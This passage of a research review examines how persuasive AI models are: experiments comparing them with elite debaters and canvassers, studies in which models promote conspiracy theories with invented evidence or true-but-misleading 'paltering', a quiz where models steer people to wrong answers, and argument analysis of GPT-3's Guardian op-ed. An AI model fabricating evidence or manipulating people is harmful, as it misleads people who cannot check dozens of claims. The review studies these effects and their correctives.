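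The researchers worked hard to find and motivate good human persuaders. They recruited 132 ordinary online workers. They also ran a three-week elimination tournament with 1,154 such workers and 9,475 conversations, then invited roughly the best tenth to take part. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters voted on which policy statements everyone would argue for and were paid to research them in advance. The 19 canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm, had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers and earned £140 an hour for taking part. The best performers in each group could win up to £1,000, except for the ordinary workers, who had a smaller bonus.

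| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Their effect, in points | Models' lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | none | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament-selected laypeople | 87 | about 13 conversations in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | about 8 paid hours of research and 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
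| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | a further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The models beat every group, and none of their leads is likely to be due to chance. Their lead over the elite debaters has a confidence interval from 3.1 to 6.1 points. Between 3% and 5% of participants dropped out after the software had matched them with a partner. In the first two experiments, more participants dropped out of conversations with humans than with models, but the models still lead under unfavourable assumptions about how those people would have answered.

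The human groups differed surprisingly little in how persuasive they were. World-class debaters moved people only 3.6 points further than random online workers did, and amateurs who had advanced through a tournament did about as well as professional canvassers. The task was somewhat unfamiliar to both kinds of expert, since competitive debaters normally try to win over judges rather than the person they are arguing with, and canvassers usually work face to face. The experiment shows that a model beats these people at persuading a stranger by typing, but it does not establish a general ranking of persuasive skill.

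Averages can hide exceptional individuals, so Hackenburg and colleagues estimated an effect for each persuader in the first two experiments, counting debaters separately before and after coaching. None of the 318 estimates exceeded the models' average of 13.9 points. The highest, for a coached debater, was 9.9. Part of that gap arises because the analysis pulls noisy scores towards the group average, and individual scores were noisy because people held only about 8 to 25 conversations each, depending on their group. Without this adjustment, three of the 318 estimates exceeded the models' average by a margin that would normally count as statistically significant. If every persuader had really been as good as the models, about 16 estimates would have done so by chance.

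The analysis detected no difference in skill among the uncoached elite debaters. They may have been about equally persuasive, or about 18 conversations each may have been too few to reveal a difference. Either way, the results make it unlikely that there is a hidden group of humans who regularly match the models.

The lead also held for each of the ten issues (3.0 to 9.6 points) and for 46 of the 49 participant subgroups examined. It was larger among people who initially disagreed with the statement (8.7 points at the 25th percentile of initial agreement, compared with 3.7 at the 75th). This is partly to be expected, because people who already agree strongly have less room to move. The lead was also slightly larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points, compared with 5.4 among those who knew more).

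### Coaching the debaters

Human players of some board games have improved by studying programs that beat them. To test whether the same would happen with persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues invited the debaters back, and 43 came. Over two four-hour sessions, the debaters could chat with the model that had beaten them, read its prompt, and review their own earlier conversations, which the researchers had labelled with how much each had persuaded the other person. At any point in a transcript, they could also see what the model would have written in their place.

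The debaters did change how they wrote. Their messages grew by about ten words, or 19%, and they made 1.6 more fact-checkable claims per conversation, a rise of 54%. Their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to 2.5. In the analysis that combines the first two experiments, the models' lead was 6.0 points over the uncoached debaters and 4.1 over the coached ones. (The 4.6 points in the table comes from a different statistical model.)

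The study provides weaker evidence about coaching than about the models' lead. The researchers did not randomly assign debaters to be coached, so any improvement might also come from practice or from less committed debaters staying away. Eight hours is also a short time to change habits that debaters had built over an average of nine years of competition. Still, the result fairly convincingly rules out the possibility that the models were winning with a trick that a skilled person could quickly copy.

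### Raising money

People who change their rating of their attitude by ten points may not act any differently, and some earlier work had found that a model's effect on attitudes did not predict its effect on actions. The fourth experiment therefore let participants give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The AI persuader was Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers instructed to explain what a donation achieves in practice.

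Compared with the control group, people who had talked to a canvasser gave about 6p more and people who had talked to the model gave about 17p more. The researchers therefore say the model was nearly three times as effective. That ratio is uncertain because the confidence interval for the canvassers runs from zero to almost 13p. The difference of 10.8p between the model and the canvassers is more certain, with an interval from 6.4p to 15.1p. The model persuaded more people to give and obtained more from those who gave.

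Participants also rated their conversation partner on seven things that might encourage giving, such as stirring their emotions, helping them to plan a donation or showing what the money would do. The model scored higher on all seven, although the researchers had told it to pursue only one, showing what the money would do. Participants also rated it as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to. The model may have been better at everything, but people who enjoy a conversation tend to rate everything about it highly, so these ratings are not much use for finding out why people gave.

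The stakes were also low. The model's extra 17p came from a bonus that people had only just received, and giving it is a much smaller commitment than the monthly direct debit street fundraisers generally hope to secure.

### Human length and human speed

The elite debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the models wrote 294 words in under a second. To find out how much these differences mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues added a group of models that had to write replies about as long as the debaters' and wait about as long before each one.

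Controlling the delay was simple, but the models did not follow instructions about length very closely. Some kept writing too much and others too little. The researchers therefore set a new target every day, using the formula

target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

where E is the debaters' average length, M is the model's average so far and p is the share of the planned conversations already finished. Suppose that the debaters' average is 51 words and that a model has averaged 60 words over the first 40% of its conversations. Its next target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6, or 45 words. If it meets that target from then on, its overall average will be 51.

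Under these limits, the difference between the models and the coached debaters was 0.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). In the same experiment, models without limits led the same debaters by 4.1 points. This is the study's most informative result, because the researchers assigned the limits at random and could therefore attribute the loss of the lead to them.

It is less clear which part of the limits was responsible. Hackenburg and colleagues believe that long, instant replies let a model include more information, and that the information persuades. Two further findings fit this account. The limits reduced the average number of fact-checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Participants' ratings of how strong the partner's arguments were and of how much they had learned also each fell by about 12 points out of 100, while ratings of feeling understood and of enjoyment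 fell by only 6 or 7. The partner seemed more human with the limits in place.

Still, the limits changed length, speed and the number of claims together. A shorter reply has less room for an example, an answer to an objection or the step that connects a fact to the conclusion, so it may contain a worse argument as well as fewer facts. Waiting a minute and a half between messages may also make people lose interest. The study did not separate these explanations, which it could have done by having models write long replies with few checkable claims, or short ones without any delay.

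### How much the number of claims explains

Across the study's conditions, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect, with claims measured on a logarithmic scale, where going from 5 claims to 10 counts for as much as going from 20 to 40. When the researchers analysed individual conversations and controlled for the number of claims, they found no clear remaining difference between humans and models.

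The 89% is weaker evidence than it appears because it comes from a straight line fitted to the averages of only 13 conditions. In the first two experiments only four of the groups were human, and these also differed in training, preparation and pay. Groups of people who prepare more tend both to know more facts and to argue better. The models also differ from one another in many ways, and the fitted line cannot be used to determine which of these differences made some groups more persuasive. Data from individual conversations have the same problem, because the claims made in them were not randomly assigned either.

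The debaters also seem to have got more out of each claim than the models did. After coaching, they made 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies a rise from about 3.0 to about 4.6. The models under limits made about 12 and did no better. When the models went from 37 claims to 12, they lost 4.2 points. If the same proportional change in the number of claims always had the same effect, models with 12 claims should have beaten debaters with 4.6 by roughly 3.5 points, which is well outside the confidence interval for the difference between them. The debaters may have picked claims that mattered more to the conclusion, or replied more closely to what the other person had written. Either would be a difference in the quality of argument, which counting claims cannot detect.

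The two findings are compatible. The volume of information probably explains much of the gap between a model writing freely and a person typing. But a good debater can make up for having less information, possibly by arguing better.

### False claims and suspicion

In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the settings that made models more persuasive often made them less accurate. In the expert study, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, so a model did not need to make more false claims than humans to be more persuasive.

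But false claims did not seem to make a model less persuasive either. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and one would expect the reverse if people had been discounting the false ones. This is slightly at odds with the 2025 finding that additional inaccurate claims added almost nothing once the total was held constant. However, a persuader who makes many claims usually makes many accurate ones, and neither study varied the two counts separately, so comparing conditions is a poor way to settle the question.

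The participants' suspicions are more direct evidence. Their sense that a partner had lied to them correlated at only .05 with how inaccurate the partner's claims had been, which accounts for a quarter of one per cent of the variation. The correlation may be weak partly because automatic fact-checkers make mistakes, people interpret questions about lying differently, and someone can be wrong without lying. Even so, it should have been much stronger if participants were good at noticing false claims.

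A person who reads 37 claims in 15 minutes, many of them about matters such as pension costs or the legal status of museum collections, has no realistic way to check them all. Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, distinguishes persuasion from manipulation in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026). He describes persuasion as changing minds by giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as bypassing that process through deception. Reasons that arrive faster than anyone can inspect them fall somewhere in between, because each may be honest but the reader has to take most of them on trust.

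Participants in the donation experiment rated the models' arguments as stronger than the canvassers', and rated the models' arguments lower when the researchers forced them to be short. Neither rating measures whether the premises were relevant or adequately supported the conclusion. The study did not assess this, and other scholars will find it difficult to do so because Hackenburg and colleagues have released only 24 example conversations with their data. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that funded the work, does not allow them to share the rest, because the conversations often contain personal details and because someone could use them with the persuasion scores to train more persuasive models. Those are sensible reasons, but they leave other scholars unable to read most of the arguments behind the best evidence that models out-argue experts.

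### What remained months later

In September 2026 the researchers invited all participants back for another survey, typically about ten months after their conversation for the first two experiments and about five months for the third. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 15% of its original size. The effects of human persuaders had also faded substantially. Participants in the fourth experiment received a new £1 bonus after four and a half months, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on how much they gave.

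The researchers did not preregister this survey, and people who answer an invitation after ten months may not be typical of the original participants. The direction of the result is hardly in doubt, though, because GPT-4o's effect in the 2025 experiments had already shrunk by more than half after one month.

The fading of the effect is relevant to how people were persuaded. According to the elaboration likelihood model, a theory in social psychology, people sometimes weigh the content of a message and sometimes rely on cues such as how credible the speaker seems. Hölbling and colleagues suggest that models may be strongest when people weigh the content. But the theory also predicts that attitudes formed in that way will last longer than others, and this effect lost 85% of its size within a year. Participants may have weighed the claims but then forgotten them, since few people remember 37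 facts about a policy they had no plans to think about again. They also went back to friends, newspapers and feeds that may have told them the opposite. It is equally possible that the amount of detail impressed them at the time without giving them reasons they adopted as their own. The survey recorded participants' final attitudes, which is not enough to choose between these explanations.

### Speech, strangers and unpaid audiences

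Some of the experiments' rules made persuasion harder for the humans. To keep out text written by AI, the researchers disabled copying and pasting for everyone, so debaters could not use prepared answers. Human persuaders also could not type while they waited for a reply. These restrictions kept the comparison clean, but a campaign worker answering messages at a desk would face neither.

Communicating by text probably matters more. A debater who writes 54 words in 95 seconds averages about 34 words a minute, and most people speak several times faster. In a spoken conversation, humans could deliver much more information, while a model would lose much of its advantage because people can't listen to 294 words in under a second. The models' lead vanished when they had to write at human length and speed, so it might also shrink in speech, though Hackenburg and colleagues don't predict this. They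 note that rapport and physical presence may help humans face to face, but that earlier research found little benefit from replacing text with video or adding attentive listening.

The persuaders and participants were also strangers to one another, whereas people usually get political messages from sources they know something about, and often from friends. The researchers add that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might have done better than the people they tested. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, would also count building relationships, holding attention and shaping what a whole public takes for granted as persuasion, and fifteen minutes of typing about one policy measures very little of this.

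Finally, Hackenburg and colleagues again paid the participants to take part, and they accept that outside an experiment, a message's reach may matter more than its persuasiveness. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency now had access to superhuman persuasion, its effects should be visible, and that there is no evidence of them. The argument is somewhat convincing, especially alongside the eight-week field experiment that barely changed political views. It is weaker evidence about how persuasive the conversations themselves are, because a model could be more persuasive than any human and still have little influence if hardly anyone chooses to talk politics with it.

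Researchers at the University of Zurich tried to measure persuasion among people who had chosen to argue. They secretly posted 1,783 AI-written comments on Reddit's r/changemyview, where users invite others to change their minds. According to The Decoder, the comments earned 137 "deltas", which users give to comments that have changed or seriously challenged their view. PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment* gives the widely repeated result that the comments were three to six times as persuasive as those of humans. But the users had not consented, and the university told 404 Media for *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* that the results would not be published, so there is no finished study in which to check how the researchers chose their human comparison.

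## Experiments in which models argue for false conclusions

Researchers can test whether persuasion depends on good reasons by having a model argue for a false conclusion. If audiences respond to the quality of an argument, a model should change fewer minds when it defends a false conclusion than when it defends a true one.

### Why a false conclusion should be a handicap

The expectation that false conclusions are harder to argue for assumes that people discount weak arguments. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, cite research in which strong arguments moved people more than weak ones. Three of them had already found that a model could talk people out of conspiracy theories by answering their particular reasons for believing them. One of the three, Gordon Pennycook, told MIT Sloan that "evidence matters much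 more than we thought it did".

The other premise is that false conclusions have weaker support than true ones. For example, there is far more evidence that the Earth is round than that it is flat, and the evidence is better. If both premises are true, arguments for false conclusions should be less persuasive.

This doesn't quite follow, because one premise is about the evidence that exists and the other is about the evidence an audience sees. These match only if the persuader uses only real evidence, or if the audience notices when it doesn't. A model that invents a study can make a flat Earth look well supported. Even a persuader who uses only true premises can pick the few that favor a false conclusion and leave out the rest.

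### Conspiracy theories, for and against

Costello and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Only those who rated it between 25 and 75 then chatted with a model, which was randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. In three of the experiments, the researchers allowed the models to invent evidence for either side. An automatic fact-checker rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so models arguing for a theory were nearly always arguing for a false conclusion.

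The researchers did not use a control group because people in earlier experiments who chatted about something else had hardly changed their beliefs. The results are therefore before-and-after changes and cannot be directly compared with the persuasive effects in the political experiments.

| Model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory, in points | Change when arguing against it, in points | False claims when arguing for it |
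|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without most of its safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only true claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

In the first two experiments, models were not measurably less persuasive on average when they argued for a false conclusion, though the confidence intervals allow for a disadvantage of up to about 1 point in the first experiment and 3.6 points in the second. GPT-4o's ordinary safeguards also made almost no difference, and it argued for the theory in 97% of conversations with or without them.

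The newer models in the fourth experiment changed people's beliefs more, and wrote about twice as much per conversation. Making more false claims did not clearly make them more persuasive. Gemini had the largest share of false claims and raised belief the least of the three, although it also argued for the theory less reliably than Claude (in 88% of conversations versus 97%).

In the first experiment, large shifts were more common among people who heard the case against their theory, which the averages don't show. Of these people, 16% moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for their theory. Costello and colleagues suggest that truth may have an advantage when people change their minds a great deal. Part of the difference could come from the scale, though. Participants started at 55 on average, and someone who starts at 65 can fall by 40 points but can't rise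 by 40.

Participants also rated the arguments, and here the results are worse for the idea that people recognise good reasons. In the first experiment, they gave the arguments for conspiracy theories 4.11 out of 5 for strength and the arguments against them 3.84. They reported learning more from the model that promoted the theory and found it less adversarial, but thought the two about equally unbiased. Their trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, and slightly more after the misleading kind. The second experiment produced much the same pattern. (One sentence in the paper reports higher ratings for the other side when all four experiments are pooled, which contradicts the abstract and the discussion and is probably a slip.)

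The higher ratings are understandable to some extent, because participants had chosen theories they found partly credible, and one model was agreeing with them while the other was correcting them. Arguments for a conspiracy theory are also more likely to contain something new to the listener, especially if the model invented it. But more than a quarter of the checkable claims behind the higher-rated arguments were false, as were nearly all the conclusions, so an audience's rating of argument strength is a poor substitute for an assessment of cogency.

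### Corrections

Everyone who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory was then told that the model might have used false information, and chatted with a new instance of GPT-4o that rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points and left it 5.8 points below where it started. In the second, one participant's belief that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 after a conversation with GPT-4o, then fell to 10 after the correction.

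The correction worked under ideal conditions. It came within minutes, the correcting model had access to the whole conversation, and the researchers had just told participants that they had probably been exposed to false claims. People who encounter a misleading chatbot elsewhere would not have these advantages. Still, the correction seems to have done more than make people distrust whatever they had heard last, because in the fourth experiment, people who had heard the case against their theory got the same kind of follow-up and their belief in the theory remained reduced.

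### Telling the model to use only true claims

In the third experiment, the researchers no longer allowed standard GPT-4o to invent evidence and told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The change in belief towards the theory fell to 4.6 points, while the change away from it stayed at about 11. The instruction therefore reduced the effect of arguing for false conclusions by almost two-thirds, without detectably reducing the effect of arguing against them. In the political experiments, by contrast, the settings that made models more persuasive often made them less accurate.

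Part of the drop occurred because GPT-4o did not promote the theory in 14.8% of the conversations in which it was supposed to, and often argued against it while laying out the facts. Those conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was still only 64% of what it had been when it was free to make things up. Among theories it would have argued either for or against, arguing for them changed belief by 3.1 points less than arguing against them, with a confidence interval that barely excludes zero.

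The number of claims does not seem to explain the drop. Conversations in the second and third experiments contained almost the same number of concrete, checkable claims about the theory, averaging 12.6 and 12.0 across both sides. A similar amount of information therefore persuaded people much less when it had to be true and the conclusion was false. This qualifies the claim-density explanation, although the two groups were recruited separately and the researchers treat everything in the third experiment as exploratory. Participants in the third experiment were also about eleven years younger on average than those in the second, but this probably matters little because age did not predict how much people's views changed.

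Weak arguments and weak support thus put a model at a disadvantage, as expected, when it has to use real evidence and be honest about each claim.

Restricting a model to true claims only partly handicaps it, because true claims can mislead too. Costello and colleagues call this paltering. Suppose a model tells someone that governments have seeded clouds from aircraft, that aircraft leave long white trails, and that officials have sometimes kept experiments on the public secret. Each statement is true, but together they do very little to show that the trails are a secret experiment. In Govier's terms, the premises are acceptable but don't give adequate grounds. A fact-checker can catch an invented study, which fails on acceptability, but would find nothing false by checking the cloud-seeding argument claim by claim.

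This appears to have happened often. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, standard GPT-4o raised belief by 11.5 points when it was allowed to invent claims and by 5.1 points when it was not. High accuracy scores like GPT-5.6's therefore don't show whether a model's conclusions follow from what it tells people.

### A model that changed sides without being told

The fourth experiment also included GPT-5.2, which behaved very differently from Claude, Gemini and Grok. When told to argue for a conspiracy theory and allowed to invent evidence, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and declined in another 15.6%. Only 3.6% of its claims were false. People who talked to it when it had these instructions ended up 14 points less convinced of their theory.

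Costello and colleagues describe this as almost complete refusal, which is a slight overstatement because GPT-5.2 tried to promote the theory in about a fifth of conversations. Still, the result shows that a capable commercial model can resist this kind of misuse without a special instruction from the user. The experiment does not show which part of OpenAI's training was responsible. The three other developers' models, tested at the same time with their default safety settings, promoted the theories almost every time.

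### What people would tell others

In the same experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. Arguments for the true side had a much larger effect on what they would post. Among participants who heard the case against their theory, the share who would post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. Among those who heard the case for it, the share who would post in favour rose by 8.8 points with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and 4.1 with Gemini, but none of these increases was statistically significant.

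In conversations where the model followed instructions, the change towards posting against conspiracies was about three times as large as the change in the other direction. The paper gives a ratio of 28 for the whole sample, but GPT-5.2's refusals inflate it.

Costello and colleagues think people are more careful in public because sharing something false can damage their reputation. This fits the idea of a commitment in argumentation theory, since someone who posts a theory may have to defend it, unlike someone who only raises their private confidence in it from 50 to 70. The advantage for the true side persisted even among people whose private belief had not moved towards the model's position, so it didn't simply reflect a change in belief. These people may have known only that many others regard such theories as foolish, without spotting what was wrong with the argument. No participant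 published anything, because the researchers considered it unethical to encourage real posts.

### Right and wrong answers in a quiz

Conspiracy theories are hard for participants to check, and nobody paid these participants to get them right. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* addresses both problems. In its main experiment, 888 people took a ten-question quiz and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, while others chatted during each question with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of 354 people who earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they argued for. Each question had two possible answers, and software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong one. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be an AI and might not be helpful, and the rules barred them from searching the web.

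Quiz takers chose the persuader's answer 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude and 59.9% of the time when it was a human. A second experiment tested DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, with some different questions.

| Persuader | Correct answers alone | Correct answers when the persuader argued for the right answer | Correct answers when the persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
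| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid humans | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% |

Claude was better than the humans at both helping and misleading. DeepSeek was reliably better only at misleading. On the kinds of question that both experiments used, it got people to choose the wrong answer 34.7% of the time, compared with 28.2% for the humans. This comparison is weaker because the humans had taken part in the earlier experiment.

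Claude lowered accuracy by 15.1 percentage points when it argued for wrong answers and raised it by 12.2 when it argued for right ones. But people got 70% of answers right on their own, so it had more right answers to overturn than wrong ones to correct. Its honest advice eliminated about 41% of the wrong answers, and its misleading advice eliminated about 22% of the right ones. By this measure, honest advice was roughly twice as effective, and the ratio for the human persuaders was similar.

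This advantage may come from what people already know rather than from better arguments. A quiz taker who knows the capital of a country can ignore a clever argument for another city without finding the flaw in it. In the conspiracy experiments, the researchers chose participants who were unsure and so had no such knowledge, and the advantage disappeared.

### Growing suspicion over ten questions

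The models' lead over the humans shrank as the quiz went on. Claude's success rate started about 13 percentage points above the humans' and fell by about one point per question, while the humans' stayed level. Nearly all of the decline came from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer, where its success rate fell by 1.6 points per question. The small decline on the other questions could be due to chance. DeepSeek's results followed the same pattern.

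The researchers suggest that people learned to distrust a model after noticing that it had argued for a wrong answer. If a quiz taker had remained at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed Claude 60.5% of the time afterwards, compared with 72.6% otherwise. Stubbornness or prior knowledge would also produce such a gap, but then it should have appeared with human persuaders too, and it did not. Another possible reason is that people tired of the models' style, which a later Claude model rated as much more repetitive than the humans'.

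This is the clearest evidence so far that audiences can discount an unreliable arguer, but they needed ten rounds and some independent knowledge of the answers to do so. The chat about a conspiracy theory covered a single topic and typically ended within ten minutes, which gave people little chance to notice that the model was unreliable.

### Confidence and friendliness

The quiz researchers also examined whether wording might explain Claude's lead. Claude wrote about 70 words per question, and the humans wrote about 14. Claude also used more maximizers, words such as "absolutely", "completely" and "definitely", and quiz takers were more likely to follow persuaders who used them. In the researchers' statistical model, these words account for about a fifth of Claude's lead. Claude hedged less than the humans, but hedging did not predict whether quiz takers followed a persuader.

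A confident tone can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek used even more maximizers than Claude but was less persuasive. The researchers also counted words without considering how the persuader used them, and did not vary the tone independently of everything else.

In the Penn State study *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar told 477 people that they were testing an AI health assistant. Each person submitted one question from a prepared list and got a wrong answer in either a more or a less conversational style. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that one of the wrong answers was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. People found the wrong information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. According to Liao and Sundar, the more conversational style made people less inclined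 to think of the chatbot as a machine without human judgement.

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) similarly found in *The Decision to Verify* that a warm manner made people more likely to agree with a chatbot's incorrect answers. Neither warmth nor chattiness makes an argument more cogent, so these are fairly clear cases of presentation increasing agreement without better reasons.

Liao and Sundar also tested a remedy. Some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, some had to click a button to check it, some could choose whether to click, and the rest had neither icon nor button. The icon alone did not help. Trust fell only among people who clicked, and nearly half of those given the choice did. People who choose to check may be more sceptical to begin with. Yazan and colleagues found that checking depended mainly on the user, with some people always checking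 the chatbot's answers and others never doing so.

### Whether models are "bullshitting"

A program that will argue either side of a question, with real or invented evidence, seems to have little regard for truth. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described bullshit as speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true, unlike a liar, who has to pay attention to the truth in order to hide it. In 2024, the philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater argued that ChatGPT's output is bullshit in this sense.

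Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, explains that the charge that language models bullshit has soft and hard versions. Soft bullshit requires only indifference to truth, while hard bullshit also requires an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is up to. The soft charge is meant to hold whether or not a model has a mind. A model with no attitudes can't care about truth. If a model does have something like aims, the argument goes, they come from its developers, who designed it to produce convincing text. This last step is open to question, because developers can also reward correct answers in post-training.

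Critics object that the charge of bullshit is a category error. Frankfurt's account presupposes someone who can know things and care about them, and *When the Wrong AI Gets Called “Bullshit”* argues that language models are not agents of that kind. Fisher adds that a model without intentions may not be a speaker at all. Wind in the trees can sound like "shhh" without telling anyone to be quiet.

Fisher's solution is to remove mental states from the definition of bullshit, so that a model bullshits when it answers a factual question without first assessing whether the content is true. Models can therefore bullshit, but they don't have to, because a developer can add a check, such as having the software compare a draft answer with outside sources. In October 2023, Fisher asked ChatGPT about the time the former British prime minister John Major fell in a pond, and got a detailed story about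 a garden party in 1992. A month later, ChatGPT answered the same question by saying there was no record of such an incident. Fisher admits that other users could still get invented stories, so the change may not have been stable.

Under this definition, a model avoids bullshitting as long as its process takes some account of truth, even if its sources are poor and its answer is false. The definition also doesn't cover inference, so a model that checked every sentence of the cloud-seeding argument could still produce a bad argument without bullshitting.

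The conspiracy experiments provide limited evidence on whether models are indifferent to truth. GPT-4o made more false claims when it argued for conspiracy theories, but this isn't evidence of anything like lying, because any text that argues for a false conclusion will tend to contain more falsehoods, even if its source is indifferent to truth. The effect of instructing the model to be accurate is more informative, because the kind of conclusion stayed the same. False claims in favour of the theories fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, so something in the model distinguishes true claims from false ones well enough to act on an instruction, which would not happen if the model were completely insensitive to truth.

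This does not refute the charge of indifference, however, because a person who can tell true from false but uses the distinction only on request is close to what Frankfurt had in mind. The charge fits GPT-5.2 less well, since it kept to accurate claims even when its instructions allowed it to invent them. But training could have produced this behavior by making certain refusals and corrections likely, without the model assessing each claim before writing it. Researchers would have to study how the model produces its claims to find out whether it assesses them, because measuring what an audience believes afterwards can't show this.

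## Close analysis of machine-written arguments

Neither audiences nor fact-checkers can settle whether a model's reasons support its conclusions, so somebody has to read the arguments one at a time. A well-known early attempt concerns an opinion piece that *The Guardian* published in September 2020 under the headline "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?" The text came from GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had introduced that year.

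The newspaper asked for about 500 words in simple language on why humans have nothing to fear from AI. The prompt also supplied opening lines, in which the writer introduces itself as an artificial intelligence, and the argument that self-driving cars will make roads safer. GPT-3 had not been through the post-training that later turned such models into assistants, so it wrote the opinion piece by continuing the text it was given.

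### How CAPNA works

In *How persuasive is AI-generated argumentation?*, Hinton and Wagemans (2023) analysed the article with the Comprehensive Assessment Procedure for Natural Argumentation (CAPNA). Martin Hinton developed the procedure for arguments people make in ordinary language. He defines argumentation as "a process involving the expression of reasoning in language", and the analyst tests the process, the reasoning and the expression in turn. If an argument fails a test, the analyst either rejects it or rewords it and tests it again.

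Before any testing, the analyst has to decide whether the passage contains an argument and, if so, of what type. Hinton and Wagemans do this with a procedure that Wagemans designed. The analyst rewrites the passage as "conclusion, because premise" and looks at which subjects and predicates recur. In "a is X, because a is Y", both statements are about the same thing. In "a is X, because b is X", the arguer says the same thing about two different things, as the speaker at the parents' evening did about minds and muscles. These are two of the four possible forms. The analyst then labels each statement as one of fact, value or policy, and names the "lever", the principle that lets the premise support the conclusion. In the homework speech, the lever was that a mind is similar to a muscle.

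The argument's form and labels together determine its place in Wagemans's Periodic Table of Arguments, a classification of argument types. The table serves much the same purpose as a catalogue of argument schemes, and the questions that follow work like critical questions.

| Stage | What the analyst asks |
|---|---|
| Process | Does the conclusion bear on the issue? Does the arguer accept the burden of proof? Does the conclusion add anything to the premise? Is the argument permissible and polite in its setting? |
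| Reasoning: the premise | Is the premise acceptable? |
| Reasoning: the lever | Does the link hold? For an appeal to authority, is the source an authority on this claim? For an analogy, are the two things similar? |
| Expression | Is the language clear, consistent and coherent? Does the argument depend on hidden implications, or on a mistake about how language relates to reality? |

### Three arguments from the Guardian article

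In one paragraph, GPT-3 wrote that humans would go on hating and fighting each other while it watched from the background. It added that they would not have to worry about fighting it "because they have nothing to fear". Hinton and Wagemans restate this as "They would not have to worry because they have nothing to fear". Both statements are value judgements about the same people, and the lever linking them is that having nothing to fear is a criterion for not having to worry. The conclusion is on topic but adds almost nothing to the premise, so the argument is circular and fails at the process stage.

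The newspaper's instructions already included the phrase "nothing to fear", so GPT-3 in effect used the conclusion it was supposed to defend as a reason for that conclusion. This restatement is a little harsh because it leaves out the words about fighting. With those words, the conclusion is narrower than the premise, but it is no better supported, since anyone who expected a fight with AI would not accept that there was nothing to fear.

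Near the end of the article, GPT-3 wrote that it hoped its piece would contribute to the philosophical debate about AI, then quoted "one of my American readers", who seldom agreed with its views but found its writing "certainly entertaining". Hinton and Wagemans read this as an appeal to authority: the piece contributes to the debate because an American reader said so. They note there is no evidence this reader exists, but provisionally accept the premise and test the lever, which links the premise to the conclusion. The argument fails there because an unnamed reader is not an authority on anything.

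If the passage is an argument, it is a bad one. But the reader in the text said only that the writing was entertaining, not that the piece contributed to the debate, and GPT-3 had merely expressed a hope. Another analyst could decide that the passage contains no argument and stop at the first step. Human columnists sometimes quote readers' letters in this way, which may be why a model trained on their writing invented one.

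The only argument to pass was that GPT-3 is a servant of humans because it does only what humans program it to do. Hinton and Wagemans accept the premise because whatever software does is ultimately a product of its programming, even if the programmers did not intend every result. They also accept the lever, since something that does only what another tells it can fairly be called a servant. They find nothing wrong with the wording.

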